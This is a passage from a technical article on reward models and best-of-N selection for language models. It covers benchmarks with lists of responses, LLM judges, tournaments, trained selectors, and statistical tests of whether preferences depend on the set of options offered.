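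The result changes when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that they are occasionally enormous. In the last column, 1% of responses receive an extra error so large that one of them is always picked if the set contains any, whatever its quality. Such a response might, for example, contain a phrase that the reward model scores far too highly. The chance that a set contains no such response is $0.99^N$, which is 96% for N = 4 but only 53% for N = 64. Average quality therefore rises and then falls, reaching 0.15 by N = 256, barely better than a random response. This reward model still ranks 74.5% of random pairs correctly, so a pairwise benchmark would hardly distinguish it from the one with normal errors.

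### Benchmarks with more than two responses

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests both kinds of choice on the same material, responses from 14 language models to real users' prompts. GPT-4 Turbo scored each response on a five-point scale. The team used these scores to build over 18,000 pairs (although the counts in the paper's appendix add up to 17,131) and 3,786 lists. Each list has one winner and two to five lower-scoring responses, and a reward model passes only if it prefers the winner to every other response.

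| Model | Helpfulness, pairs | Helpfulness, lists | Harmlessness, pairs | Harmlessness, lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 63.9% | 81.4% | 68.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.8% | 70.5% | 76.4% | 51.8% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 77.4% | 60.4% | 79.5% | 67.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 62.7% | 75.9% | 60.3% |

Accuracy was 17.5 percentage points lower on lists than on pairs, averaged over 19 models. Some drop was inevitable, because a model fails the whole list if it gets one comparison wrong. A pointwise model that scored responses at random would pass a quarter of the lists with three losers. A judge that tossed a coin for each comparison would pass only an eighth, because its three comparisons would be independent. This difference may partly explain why generative judges lost more accuracy on lists than pointwise reward models did.

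The judges also compared the winner with only one loser at a time, so the test can't show whether how they compare two responses depends on the other responses in the list.

The rankings of reward models on pairs and on lists agreed closely for helpfulness, with a correlation of 0.93, so a developer could have relied almost entirely on the pairs to choose a model. For harmlessness, the correlation was only 0.65. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored within a point of each other on the harmlessness pairs but more than eight points apart on the lists.

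A data error may explain some of that disagreement. Two Skywork critic models, which write a critique before choosing, each have exactly the same accuracy on harmlessness pairs as on harmlessness lists (61.4% for one model and 57.8% for the other). Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that critics are good at best-of-N selection. But passing a list requires winning several comparisons, so identical scores would be an odd coincidence, and a copying mistake seems at least as likely an explanation.

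Most of the 1,865 prompts in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) come with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% on them. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, which uses pairs. But the new prompts were also harder, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from having more answers to choose from.

In the paper's results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came first with an average of 84.1%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5% and Claude Opus 4 at 76.5%. The hardest category tested whether a response obeyed a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u", and the Skywork model scored only 66.3% on it. All three models are now more than a year old.

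Malik and colleagues tested each general-purpose language model in two formats, once picking the best of the four responses and once rating each response separately, and published the better result. A developer therefore can't tell from the ranking which format to use with a judge, or how much the judge's choices change between formats.

A category called Ties has 102 prompts with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should exceed the spread among the right ones. Suppose it gives "red" 2.0, "green" 1.6 and "brown" 0.9. The gap of 0.7 is larger than the spread of 0.4, so it passes. If "green" got 1.2 instead, the order would still be correct, but the spread of 0.8 would exceed the gap of 0.3. In reinforcement learning, such a model would reward choosing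 "red" over "green" more than choosing "green" over "brown".

### From benchmark scores to better picks

A benchmark of selection is useful only if reward models that score well on it also select well elsewhere. Early results were encouraging. *RM-Bench* (2024) used reward models to pick among answers that Tulu 2 13B, a small open model, wrote to mathematics and coding problems. Reward models with higher benchmark scores generally produced larger improvements.

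Zhou and colleagues had pointwise reward models pick the best of five responses to prompts from three outside benchmarks. Models that ranked higher on RMB tended to pick better responses, and RMB's lists usually predicted the quality of the picks better than its pairs did. This is the clearest evidence that testing on larger sets adds information, because the pairs and lists share the same prompts and labels. The original RewardBench predicted the quality of the picks poorly.

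Malik and colleagues also report that scores on their benchmark correlate strongly with best-of-N results. The scores were less reliable for predicting the results of reinforcement learning, where a high-scoring reward model could do badly if it came from a different model family than the model being trained.

More recently, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found much weaker agreement in a test of how well reward models fit individual users. Rankings on its own benchmark had a correlation of 0.26 with best-of-N results, and rankings on two other benchmarks had correlations of 0.09. All the reported correlations are multiples of 1/35, as one would expect if only six reward models were ranked. With so few models, both the correlation of 0.26 and its difference from 0.09 could easily arise by chance.

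### Choosing among similar answers

Benchmarks with one right answer and three wrong ones make selection fairly easy, but a developer who samples several responses from one good model will mostly get answers of similar quality. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied a case closer to the developer's, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots.

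Each prompt had four responses. Two came from Llama 3.3 70B with the same instructions, a third from that model with different instructions, and the fourth from the larger Llama 405B. GPT-5 scored each response separately from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores supplied with the dataset, which are only a proxy for quality.

Picking the response that GPT-5 scored highest recovered only 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over a random pick, even though GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider acceptable. GPT-5 chose the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

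The overall correlation was misleading because 81% of the variation in the reference scores was between prompts. Some prompts get good responses from every model, and a judge can recognise this without being able to tell which response is best. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs were tied. When responses tie for first place, the developer has to pick one at random.

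In the normal case described earlier, the share of the improvement recovered equals the correlation within a prompt, whatever N is. This rule approximately holds for all five judges Landesberg tested on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Correlation across all responses | Correlation within a prompt | Improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
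| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

These figures depend heavily on the make-up of the set. Adding a deliberately bad fifth response raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%, although it was no better at telling the other four apart. On 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, picking by separate scores recovered 87% of the possible improvement. Recovery was only 2% in a pilot with four fresh samples from a single model, though the pilot covered just 24 prompts.

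### Breaking the ties

Direct comparison can reduce ties. Landesberg had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs, both by scoring each response separately and by comparing the two directly. Separate scores tied on 59.8% of the pairs and recovered 21.1% of the possible improvement, while direct comparison tied on 3.9% and recovered 61.2%. Both recovery figures are somewhat inflated, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad response that was easy to reject. But GPT-5 could often identify the better response even when it had scored both the same. Direct comparison was right on 78.5% of the 3,662 pairs where the separate scores tied but the reference scores differed.

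It is less clear that comparing pairs helps to pick the best of four responses. In one test that compared every response with every other, making six comparisons per prompt, direct comparison did worse than separate scoring. Recovery fell from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1 mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. In a larger analysis of 3,741 prompts, comparisons recovered 51.3% and separate scores 20.7%, but almost none of those prompts had a complete set of comparisons.

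GPT-5's separate scores recovered 79.8% of the improvement in the small test but about 21% elsewhere, so something other than the format must have differed. The large gain on pairs isn't good evidence of a similar gain on sets of four.

Breaking ties may also improve accuracy very little if the judge has no real preference between the tied responses. When Landesberg averaged five scores for each response, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

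### Knockout tournaments

Comparing every pair becomes expensive as N grows. Sixteen responses form 120 pairs, but a knockout tournament needs at most 15 matches, since each match eliminates at least one response. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise RM*, trained a judge to run such tournaments on solutions to mathematics problems. It reads two solutions, writes out a check of both and labels each as correct or incorrect. The tournament works as follows:

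1. Solutions with the same final answer form a team.
2. Each solution meets one from another team.
3. If the judge labels only one of them correct, that one advances. If it labels both correct, one advances at random, and if it labels both incorrect, neither does.
4. The rounds continue until one solution is left or all the survivors give the same answer.

Two solutions with different final answers can't both be correct, so the random choice in step 3 happens only after the judge has made a mistake. Teams also stop near-identical correct solutions from knocking each other out. But a common wrong answer still enters the tournament many times, which gives it more chances to survive.

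The judge compares two solutions at a time in both training and use, so a larger N never gives it a longer input than it was trained for, but it does add rounds. If a correct solution wins each match 90% of the time, it has a 66% chance of winning all four rounds among 16 solutions and a 53% chance of winning all six rounds among 64, though another correct solution may win if it loses. If the judge's verdicts form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), the winner depends on the pairings, so adding one weak solution could change the winner by rearranging the matches.

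The training pairs came from tournaments between 24 solutions to each problem, so the judge learned from the kinds of matches it would later decide. On the harder half of MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the tournament achieved a relative improvement of 40% to 60% over conventional reward models. This improvement combines the effects of a new judge, new training data and the tournament itself.

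### Selectors trained on whole sets

A joint judge can instead read all the candidates at once and name the best. Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, used reinforcement learning to train the small model Qwen3-1.7B to do this, rewarding it whenever it chose a correct solution. Each comparison set used in training had 2 to 16 candidates, of which at least one and no more than half were correct. The table shows results on problems from three mathematics competitions, for which Qwen3-1.7B also wrote the candidates.

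| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random candidate | 45% | 38% | 25% |
| Most common answer | 63% | 53% | 25% |
| Selector before training | 49% | 38% | 27% |
| Selector after training | 65% | 54% | 36% |
| Larger selector (8B) without this training | 66% | 55% | 39% |
| Perfect selection | 70% | 60% | 53% |

Before training, the small model was barely better than picking at random. Training brought its performance close to that of a model almost five times its size. On both AIME tests, the trained model's lead over taking the most common answer was within the variation between runs. The lead was clear on HMMT, where the most common answer was no better than a random candidate.

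The selector also worked on candidates from stronger models. With solutions by Qwen3-8B, it raised accuracy on HMMT from 40% to 56%, while perfect selection would have reached 57%. Gains on code were much smaller. A selector trained on coding problems raised accuracy from 33% to 37%, while perfect selection would have reached 46%.

Toshniwal and colleagues showed that the skill carries over to better candidates, but they didn't test it on sets larger than those seen in training. The tests used sets of eight, and training used sets of 2 to 16. A developer who wanted to choose among 64 solutions would be relying on an untested ability. The inputs would also be much longer than those in training, which excluded prompts of more than 16,000 tokens.

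### When best-of-N is close to optimal

In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested best-of-N selection using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and smaller reward models trained to imitate it. As N, the number of candidate responses, grew, the smaller models' scores for the chosen responses kept rising, while the gold scores rose more slowly and could eventually fall. In later theoretical work, Huang and colleagues concluded that best-of-N selection is not the best way to use an imperfect reward model if the aim is a high average reward.

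Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion by changing the aim to a high win rate, meaning how often the pick beats a random response. Let ε be the share of random pairs that the reward model orders wrongly. Their proof compares best-of-N selection with any target way of producing responses, and bounds how far its win rate can fall short. The bound has two parts:

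- The first grows roughly in proportion to Nε and covers the reward model's errors. A response can only win if it is among the N drawn, so selection can make it at most N times as likely as before. Rare errors therefore become at most N times as common.
- The second shrinks as N grows and covers good responses that the language model rarely produces. If the target always gives one of the best 1% of responses, a handful of draws will usually contain none of them.

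A well-chosen N balances the two. Sriraman and Block also prove that, in the worst case, no other method that only draws responses and scores them can do much better.

The guarantee requires a very accurate reward model. If the model misorders 25% of random pairs, Nε reaches 1 at N = 4, and the bound no longer rules out anything. In the normal case with the same accuracy, quality keeps improving as N grows. The bound must allow for the most harmful arrangement of errors, and a developer can't tell from pairwise accuracy alone which arrangement their model has.

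It also matters whether a method aims for a high win rate or a high average reward. A method that picks a response slightly better than a random one 99 times in 100, and a disastrous one the other time, has a win rate of 99%, but its average reward could be terrible. Sriraman and Block argue that the win rate is often the more meaningful measure, because developers who train on comparisons never observe the size of a reward. Their argument is reasonable for chat, but less reassuring where a single bad response could do serious harm.

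Their remedy for large N is to pick at random from the top-scoring responses instead of always taking the top one. In the earlier example with 1% wild errors, a set of 256 contains about 2.6 wildly overrated responses on average. Taking the top response selects one of them 92% of the time, compared with 16% for a random pick from the top 16. Average quality rises from 0.15 to about 1.2. The developer still has to decide how many top responses to choose from, and the right number depends on how common the wild errors are.

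## How to test a reward model for set dependence

To test a reward model for set dependence, a developer has to hold two responses fixed and change the other responses in the set. A fall in the quality of the model's picks as N grows is not evidence of set dependence, because large scoring errors alone can cause it.

A developer can easily test a joint judge by keeping responses A and B in the list and changing the rest to see whether its judgment between them changes. A pointwise scorer would always pass this test because it scores each response separately. Scoring one response in two different batches is still worthwhile, because the software may rescale scores within a batch. To see whether the comparison format changes the learned reward, a developer can train copies of the scorer on differently built comparison sets. Comparing the scorer's predictions with people's choices from larger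 sets shows whether fixed scores can describe those choices.

It makes sense to test people's choices before retraining anything. If the choices satisfy IIA in all the sets of interest, every format leads to the same rewards, given enough data and a model flexible enough to fit those choices.

### Comparing the odds in two sets

Suppose 200 people choose between A and B, and another 200 choose from A, B and a rewording of A.

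| Options offered | A | B | Rewording of A | Log-odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 120 | 80 | – | 0.41 |
| Three | 60 | 80 | 60 | −0.29 |

The log-odds fall by 0.69. The standard error of that change depends only on the four counts for A and B:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{120}+\frac{1}{80}+\frac{1}{60}+\frac{1}{80}} = 0.22.$$

Dividing 0.69 by the unrounded standard error gives a z-score of 3.1. If the odds had stayed the same, a change this large would occur about twice in 1,000 experiments.

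The formula assumes that the choices are independent. If a few labellers supplied most of them, the true standard error is larger, and the developer should estimate it by resampling labellers instead of choices.

This result shows that the odds changed but not why. One possible explanation is that people treat A and its rewording as a single option, since together they still beat B by 120 to 80. A rise in B's share would have violated regularity, but B would need about 100 of the 200 choices for the rise to be statistically significant.

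Smaller shifts take far more data to detect. An unrelated option typically moved Jev's log-odds by 0.20. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size in people's choices between one pair of responses, a developer would need about 1,600 choices from each set. Luce made a similar rough calculation in the book that introduced his condition, and he also arrived at thousands of choices. Pooling many pairs of responses helps only if the shifts mostly go in the same direction. If they don't, the developer needs a measure like the noise-corrected shift in the Jev study.

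### One set of rewards or two

Developers can also test for set dependence with a likelihood-ratio test, which extends to many responses. They fit the choices twice, once with the same rewards in both sets and once with separate rewards for each set, and check how much better the separate rewards fit.

In the example, A won 180 of the 340 choices that went to either A or B. The common rewards therefore give A a reward 0.12 higher than B's, which is wrong for both sets. Allowing separate rewards for each set raises the log-likelihood by 4.87. The test statistic is twice that, or 9.7, which is significant at the 5% level because it exceeds 3.84, the threshold for one extra parameter. With more responses, each additional reward difference that may vary between sets adds one parameter and raises the threshold.

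Hausman and McFadden (1981), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, devised a test that needs choices from only one kind of set. If IIA holds, leaving out everyone who chose C should not change the estimated attribute weights, because the others chose between A and B with the same odds as if C had never been there. The researcher fits the weights to all the choices, drops one option along with everyone who chose it, and fits them again. Write $\hat w_F$ and $\hat w_R$ for the weights from the full and restricted data, and $V_F$ and $V_R$ for their estimated covariance matrices. The test statistic is

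$$T = (\hat w_R - \hat w_F)^\top\,(V_R - V_F)^{-1}\,(\hat w_R - \hat w_F),$$

which follows a chi-squared distribution if the multinomial logit is correct.

Hausman and McFadden applied this test to 1,408 American households that had an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or neither. When they left out the households with no dryer, the weight on running costs almost tripled, from −0.013 to −0.036, while the weight on the purchase price stayed at −0.016. T was 20.9, above the 16.8 threshold for significance at the 1% level with six weights, so they rejected the multinomial logit.

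The test subtracts one covariance matrix from the other because the two estimates are not independent. The restricted data are part of the full data, so the estimates share much of their error. If the multinomial logit is correct, the full data also give the most precise estimate possible, and the variance of the difference between the estimates is then exactly the difference of their variances. For running costs, the two standard errors were 0.007 and 0.005, so the difference has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.007^2 - 0.005^2}$, or about 0.005. With two separate samples, the variances would have added, giving a standard error of about 0.009.

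In a finite sample, this subtraction can produce a negative variance and even a negative T, although a chi-squared variable is never negative. Hausman and McFadden occasionally saw this and treated it as harmless. *Testing for IIA with the Hausman-McFadden Test* (2011) attributes it to an improper variance matrix and warns that the same fault can invalidate the test even when T is positive.

The result also depends on which option the researcher drops. When Hausman and McFadden left out the electric dryers instead, T rose to 94.1 and households appeared to like higher running costs. Trying several options in turn makes a false alarm more likely. Hausman and McFadden also point out that a rejection may only mean that the model has the wrong list of attributes.

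They calculated that the test would detect the violation 75% or 80% of the time, depending on the option dropped, in a simple example with 1,000 choices among three options, two of which had a correlation of 0.36. But Cheng and Long (2007), in *Testing for IIA in the Multinomial Logit Model*, concluded from a series of simulations that tests based on dropping an option are unsatisfactory for applied work. Their results fit an earlier impression that such tests often reject IIA when the options seem distinct and often accept it when they are close substitutes, which is the opposite of what a developer worried about near-duplicates needs.

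When the options are written responses, each may have its own reward and appear in only one set. The estimated odds of A to B are then the number of people who chose A divided by the number who chose B. Leaving out C can't change that ratio, so the test can't detect set dependence. The test needs attributes, such as length, whose weights apply across many sets.

The test also can't detect a change that affects every choice from sets of a given size. Suppose people put twice as much weight on accuracy as on length when they compare two responses, but equal weight on both when they compare four. Their choices among four could still satisfy IIA and pass the test. To find out whether set size matters, a developer needs choices from sets of at least two sizes.

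### The limits of testing IIA in general

A group of 20 responses contains over a million possible sets of two or more, and IIA could fail in just one of them. Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, proved a lower bound on the number of choices any test needs to rule out every violation above a given size. The number must grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the sum of the sizes of all the sets under test, apart from a factor that depends on how the sets overlap.

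The proof uses violations that don't change how often each response wins overall. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 55% of the time and C beats A 55% of the time. Each response wins half of its comparisons, so a multinomial logit gives all three the same reward, as it would if every pair split evenly. A large collection of sets contains many such cycles. Each cycle can run in either direction with the same totals, so each additional one doubles the number of patterns that the test has to tell apart from even splits.

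| Sets under test | How the minimum number of choices grows with the number of responses |
|---|---|
| Every possible set | Roughly doubles with every two responses added |
| Every pair | In proportion to the number of responses |
| A single loop of pairs | Does not grow |

Seshadri and Ugander suggest a loop design for researchers with few labels. People compare each response only with the next one, and the last with the first. Rejecting IIA would show that it fails somewhere, but most comparisons would remain untested if the model passed.

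These are lower bounds, and Seshadri and Ugander don't offer a test that achieves them. A likelihood-ratio test that lets the choice probabilities in each set take any values is valid in general, but the number of choices it requires is proportional to d itself. If the comparison sets include every possible subset of 20 responses, d is about 10 million.

The bounds also describe the worst case. A test aimed at one kind of violation can work with a few hundred choices, as in the rewording example. So a developer should decide beforehand which sets matter, such as groups of eight samples from the model in use, and which violations would do harm there. Testing every pair takes much less work, but it can't replace testing those larger sets, as the earlier example of three even splits showed.

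### Telling changed weights from noisier choices

To test whether attribute weights depend on K, a developer needs responses whose attributes vary independently. If the longer responses are always more accurate, no analysis can separate the weight on length from the weight on accuracy. The developer can avoid this by writing versions of each response with and without a particular fact, each in long and short wording. People then choose from sets of different sizes, and the developer fits the weights separately for each size.

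Comparing those weights directly would be a mistake, because the multinomial logit assumes that the random part of each person's taste always has the same spread. If choices are noisier in larger sets, perhaps because people skim, the model can represent this only by shrinking all the weights. Noise that is 1.5 times as large divides every weight by 1.5 but leaves their ratios unchanged. Swait and Louviere showed in 1993 how to allow for such differences in noise when comparing two sets of choices.

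The last column of this table gives the predicted share of people who prefer a response with one more unit of accuracy over one with 1.5 more units of length.

| | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Ratio | Prefer the more accurate response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2 | 57% |
| Larger sets, noisier choices | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 55% |
| Larger sets, changed trade-off | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 40% |

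Extra noise brings the share closer to 50% but can't reverse the majority, while a changed trade-off can. Yet the weight on accuracy falls from 1.2 to 0.8 in both cases, and the fall is statistically significant if each weight has a standard error of 0.1. A researcher who looked only at that weight would therefore report a change in preferences even when only the noise had increased.

The formal test compares two fits. One gives each set size its own weights, and the other uses the same weights throughout but multiplies them all by a single free factor in the larger sets. If separate weights fit significantly better, noise alone can't explain the difference. Noise can't explain the dryer results either, because the ratio of the weight on running costs to the weight on purchase price rose from 0.8 to more than 2.

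Even then, the choices show only that the ratio changed. In the bottom row of the table, people may care less about accuracy than before, or more about length. Either change would produce the same weights if the amount of noise also changed.

The choice of sets can create a false difference in the fitted weights. Louviere et al. warn that people who happen to see sets with more high or low prices can appear more or less sensitive to price, or noisier in their choices. Raising K has a similar effect because larger sets tend to span a wider range. If lengths follow a normal distribution, the longest and shortest of two random responses differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average, compared with 2.8 for eight responses. A weight on length that falls as K rises might therefore reflect the wider range, particularly if extra length has diminishing value. To separate the effect of range from that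 of set size, the developer can add some pairs whose lengths are as far apart as the extremes of the larger sets. Near-duplicates would also distort the fitted weights, so this test should leave them out.

The same comparison of ratios works for pointwise scorers trained on different formats. Best-of-N training can enlarge every difference in reward, so a larger score gap for length is weak evidence that a scorer gives length more relative weight, unless the gap for accuracy has stayed the same.

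### Training at one size and testing at another

The most direct way to test the effect of the training format is to train one copy of a reward model on pairs and another on sets of four, then test each copy on both formats. Xu and colleagues tested their models only on pairs.

Accuracy is a poor measure here because random guessing is right half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four. A better test compares the two copies on the same test choices, using the training loss.

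In the earlier example where C rewords A, a reward model trained on pairs predicts shares of 37.5%, 25% and 37.5% for A, B and C, but the real shares are 30%, 40% and 30%. Its loss is 1.14, compared with 1.10 for predicting a third for each and 1.09 for predicting the true shares. The reward model is therefore worse than a uniform guess on the set of three, although it predicts every pair perfectly.

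If each copy does better on the size it was trained on, people's choices probably don't follow one fixed set of rewards. If the copy trained on pairs does better on both, the larger sets may simply have produced noisier labels. Three things need to be equal for these conclusions to hold:

- The two copies should learn from the same prompts, the same pool of responses and the same labellers.
- They should have the same amount of information or cost the same to label, and the developer should say which. Equal numbers of rankings and pairs are not equal amounts of data.
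- The mix of responses should be the same, unlike in the Oppenheimer experiment.

Training is also partly random, so two copies trained on identical data will disagree about some responses. The developer should train several copies on each format and check that copies trained on different formats disagree more than copies trained on the same format.

### Labelling the pairs where two models disagree

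Two copies of a reward model usually agree about most pairs, and labels for those pairs say little about which copy is better. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, select the pairs on which two reward models disagree most. They first rescale each model's scores so that its lowest is 0 and its highest is 1. For reward models 1 and 2 and responses A and B, the disagreement is

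$$\big|\,[s_1(A)-s_1(B)]-[s_2(A)-s_2(B)]\,\big|.$$

One study compared ten reward models on 1,000 prompts with five responses each. Labelling every pair of responses would have taken 10,000 judgements, so the study used only the ten pairs that each two models disagreed on most, 450 in total. Claude Sonnet 4 judged these pairs, and in a check on 200 pairs it agreed with the majority of three researchers 94.5% of the time. The resulting rankings of the reward models stayed nearly the same across five runs, while rankings based on 450 randomly selected pairs were unstable.

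The models ranked very differently than on an ordinary benchmark. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led RewardBench 2 in Malik and colleagues' results, came last and agreed with the judge on only 24.9% of its disputed pairs. The method looks for unusual pairs, so the model isn't necessarily wrong about three-quarters of ordinary ones.

Luo and colleagues did not vary the size of the comparison sets, but their method would suit a copy trained on pairs and a copy trained on sets of four. The disputed pairs would show what kind of response gains or loses from the change of format. A few adjustments would make it fit this purpose better:

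- The formula can select pairs that both copies put in the same order, if one of them simply has larger score gaps. Since the format can change the scale of the rewards, the developer should keep only pairs that the two copies order differently.
- Rescaling by the highest and lowest scores makes the selection sensitive to outliers. If a model's scores run from −5 to 5, a gap of 2 becomes 0.2. One stray score of 35 would reduce it to 0.05. Dividing by the standard deviation is less fragile, though not immune.
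- People should judge the disputed responses both as a pair and within a larger set. Labels from pairs alone would favour the copy trained on pairs if the human preference itself depends on the set.

Disputed pairs can't show how common the disagreement is, so the developer also needs labels for a random sample.

### Controls for order, repetition and quality

Adding C to a list can also change B's position. If B was last in a list of two and C now follows it, a judge that favours the last position will appear to rate B differently because of C's content. The developer should therefore put every response in every position equally often at each list size. For four responses, this takes at least four orders.

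Some lists should go to the judge twice unchanged, as in the Jev study. If the judges are people, the repeats should be far enough apart that they don't remember their answers.

The test needs to control for the quality of the added response. When adding a rewording of A lowers the odds of A to B, the cause might be the rewording's similarity to A or the fact that it is another good response. A developer can check by instead adding an unrelated response that wins pairwise comparisons as often as A does. If the odds then stay at 1.5, similarity is the likely cause.

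The number of reversals also depends on how strongly the model prefers A to B. A shift of 0.3 in log-odds reverses a 55–45 preference but reduces a 90–10 preference only to about 87–13. A test of clear-cut pairs could therefore show no reversals even if the odds shift on every pair, while a test of near-ties would overstate how often they happen in practice. Drawing pairs at random from the responses the model will judge in use avoids both problems.

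### What to report

A reader can't interpret a claim that a reward model is stable without knowing which sets it covers. A report should state:

- whether the model is a pointwise scorer or a joint judge, and whether the software rescales its scores or probabilities according to the list;
- the value of K in training and in testing, how the responses were generated, and how many near-duplicates and dominated responses the sets contained;
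- who chose, how many independent choices they made, and in what orders they saw the responses;
- the change in log-odds with its uncertainty, next to the change between identical repeats, and separately how often the preferred response changed;
- the ratios of the attribute weights at each set size, if the report claims that the weights changed or stayed the same;
- which pairs the developer selected because two models disagreed about them, and which at random;
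- how large a shift the test could have missed. In the example with a rewording, the 95% confidence interval for the fall in log-odds runs from 0.25 to 1.13. Had there been no change at all, 200 choices from each set would still have been compatible with a shift of about 0.4 in either direction, twice Jev's typical shift from an unrelated option.
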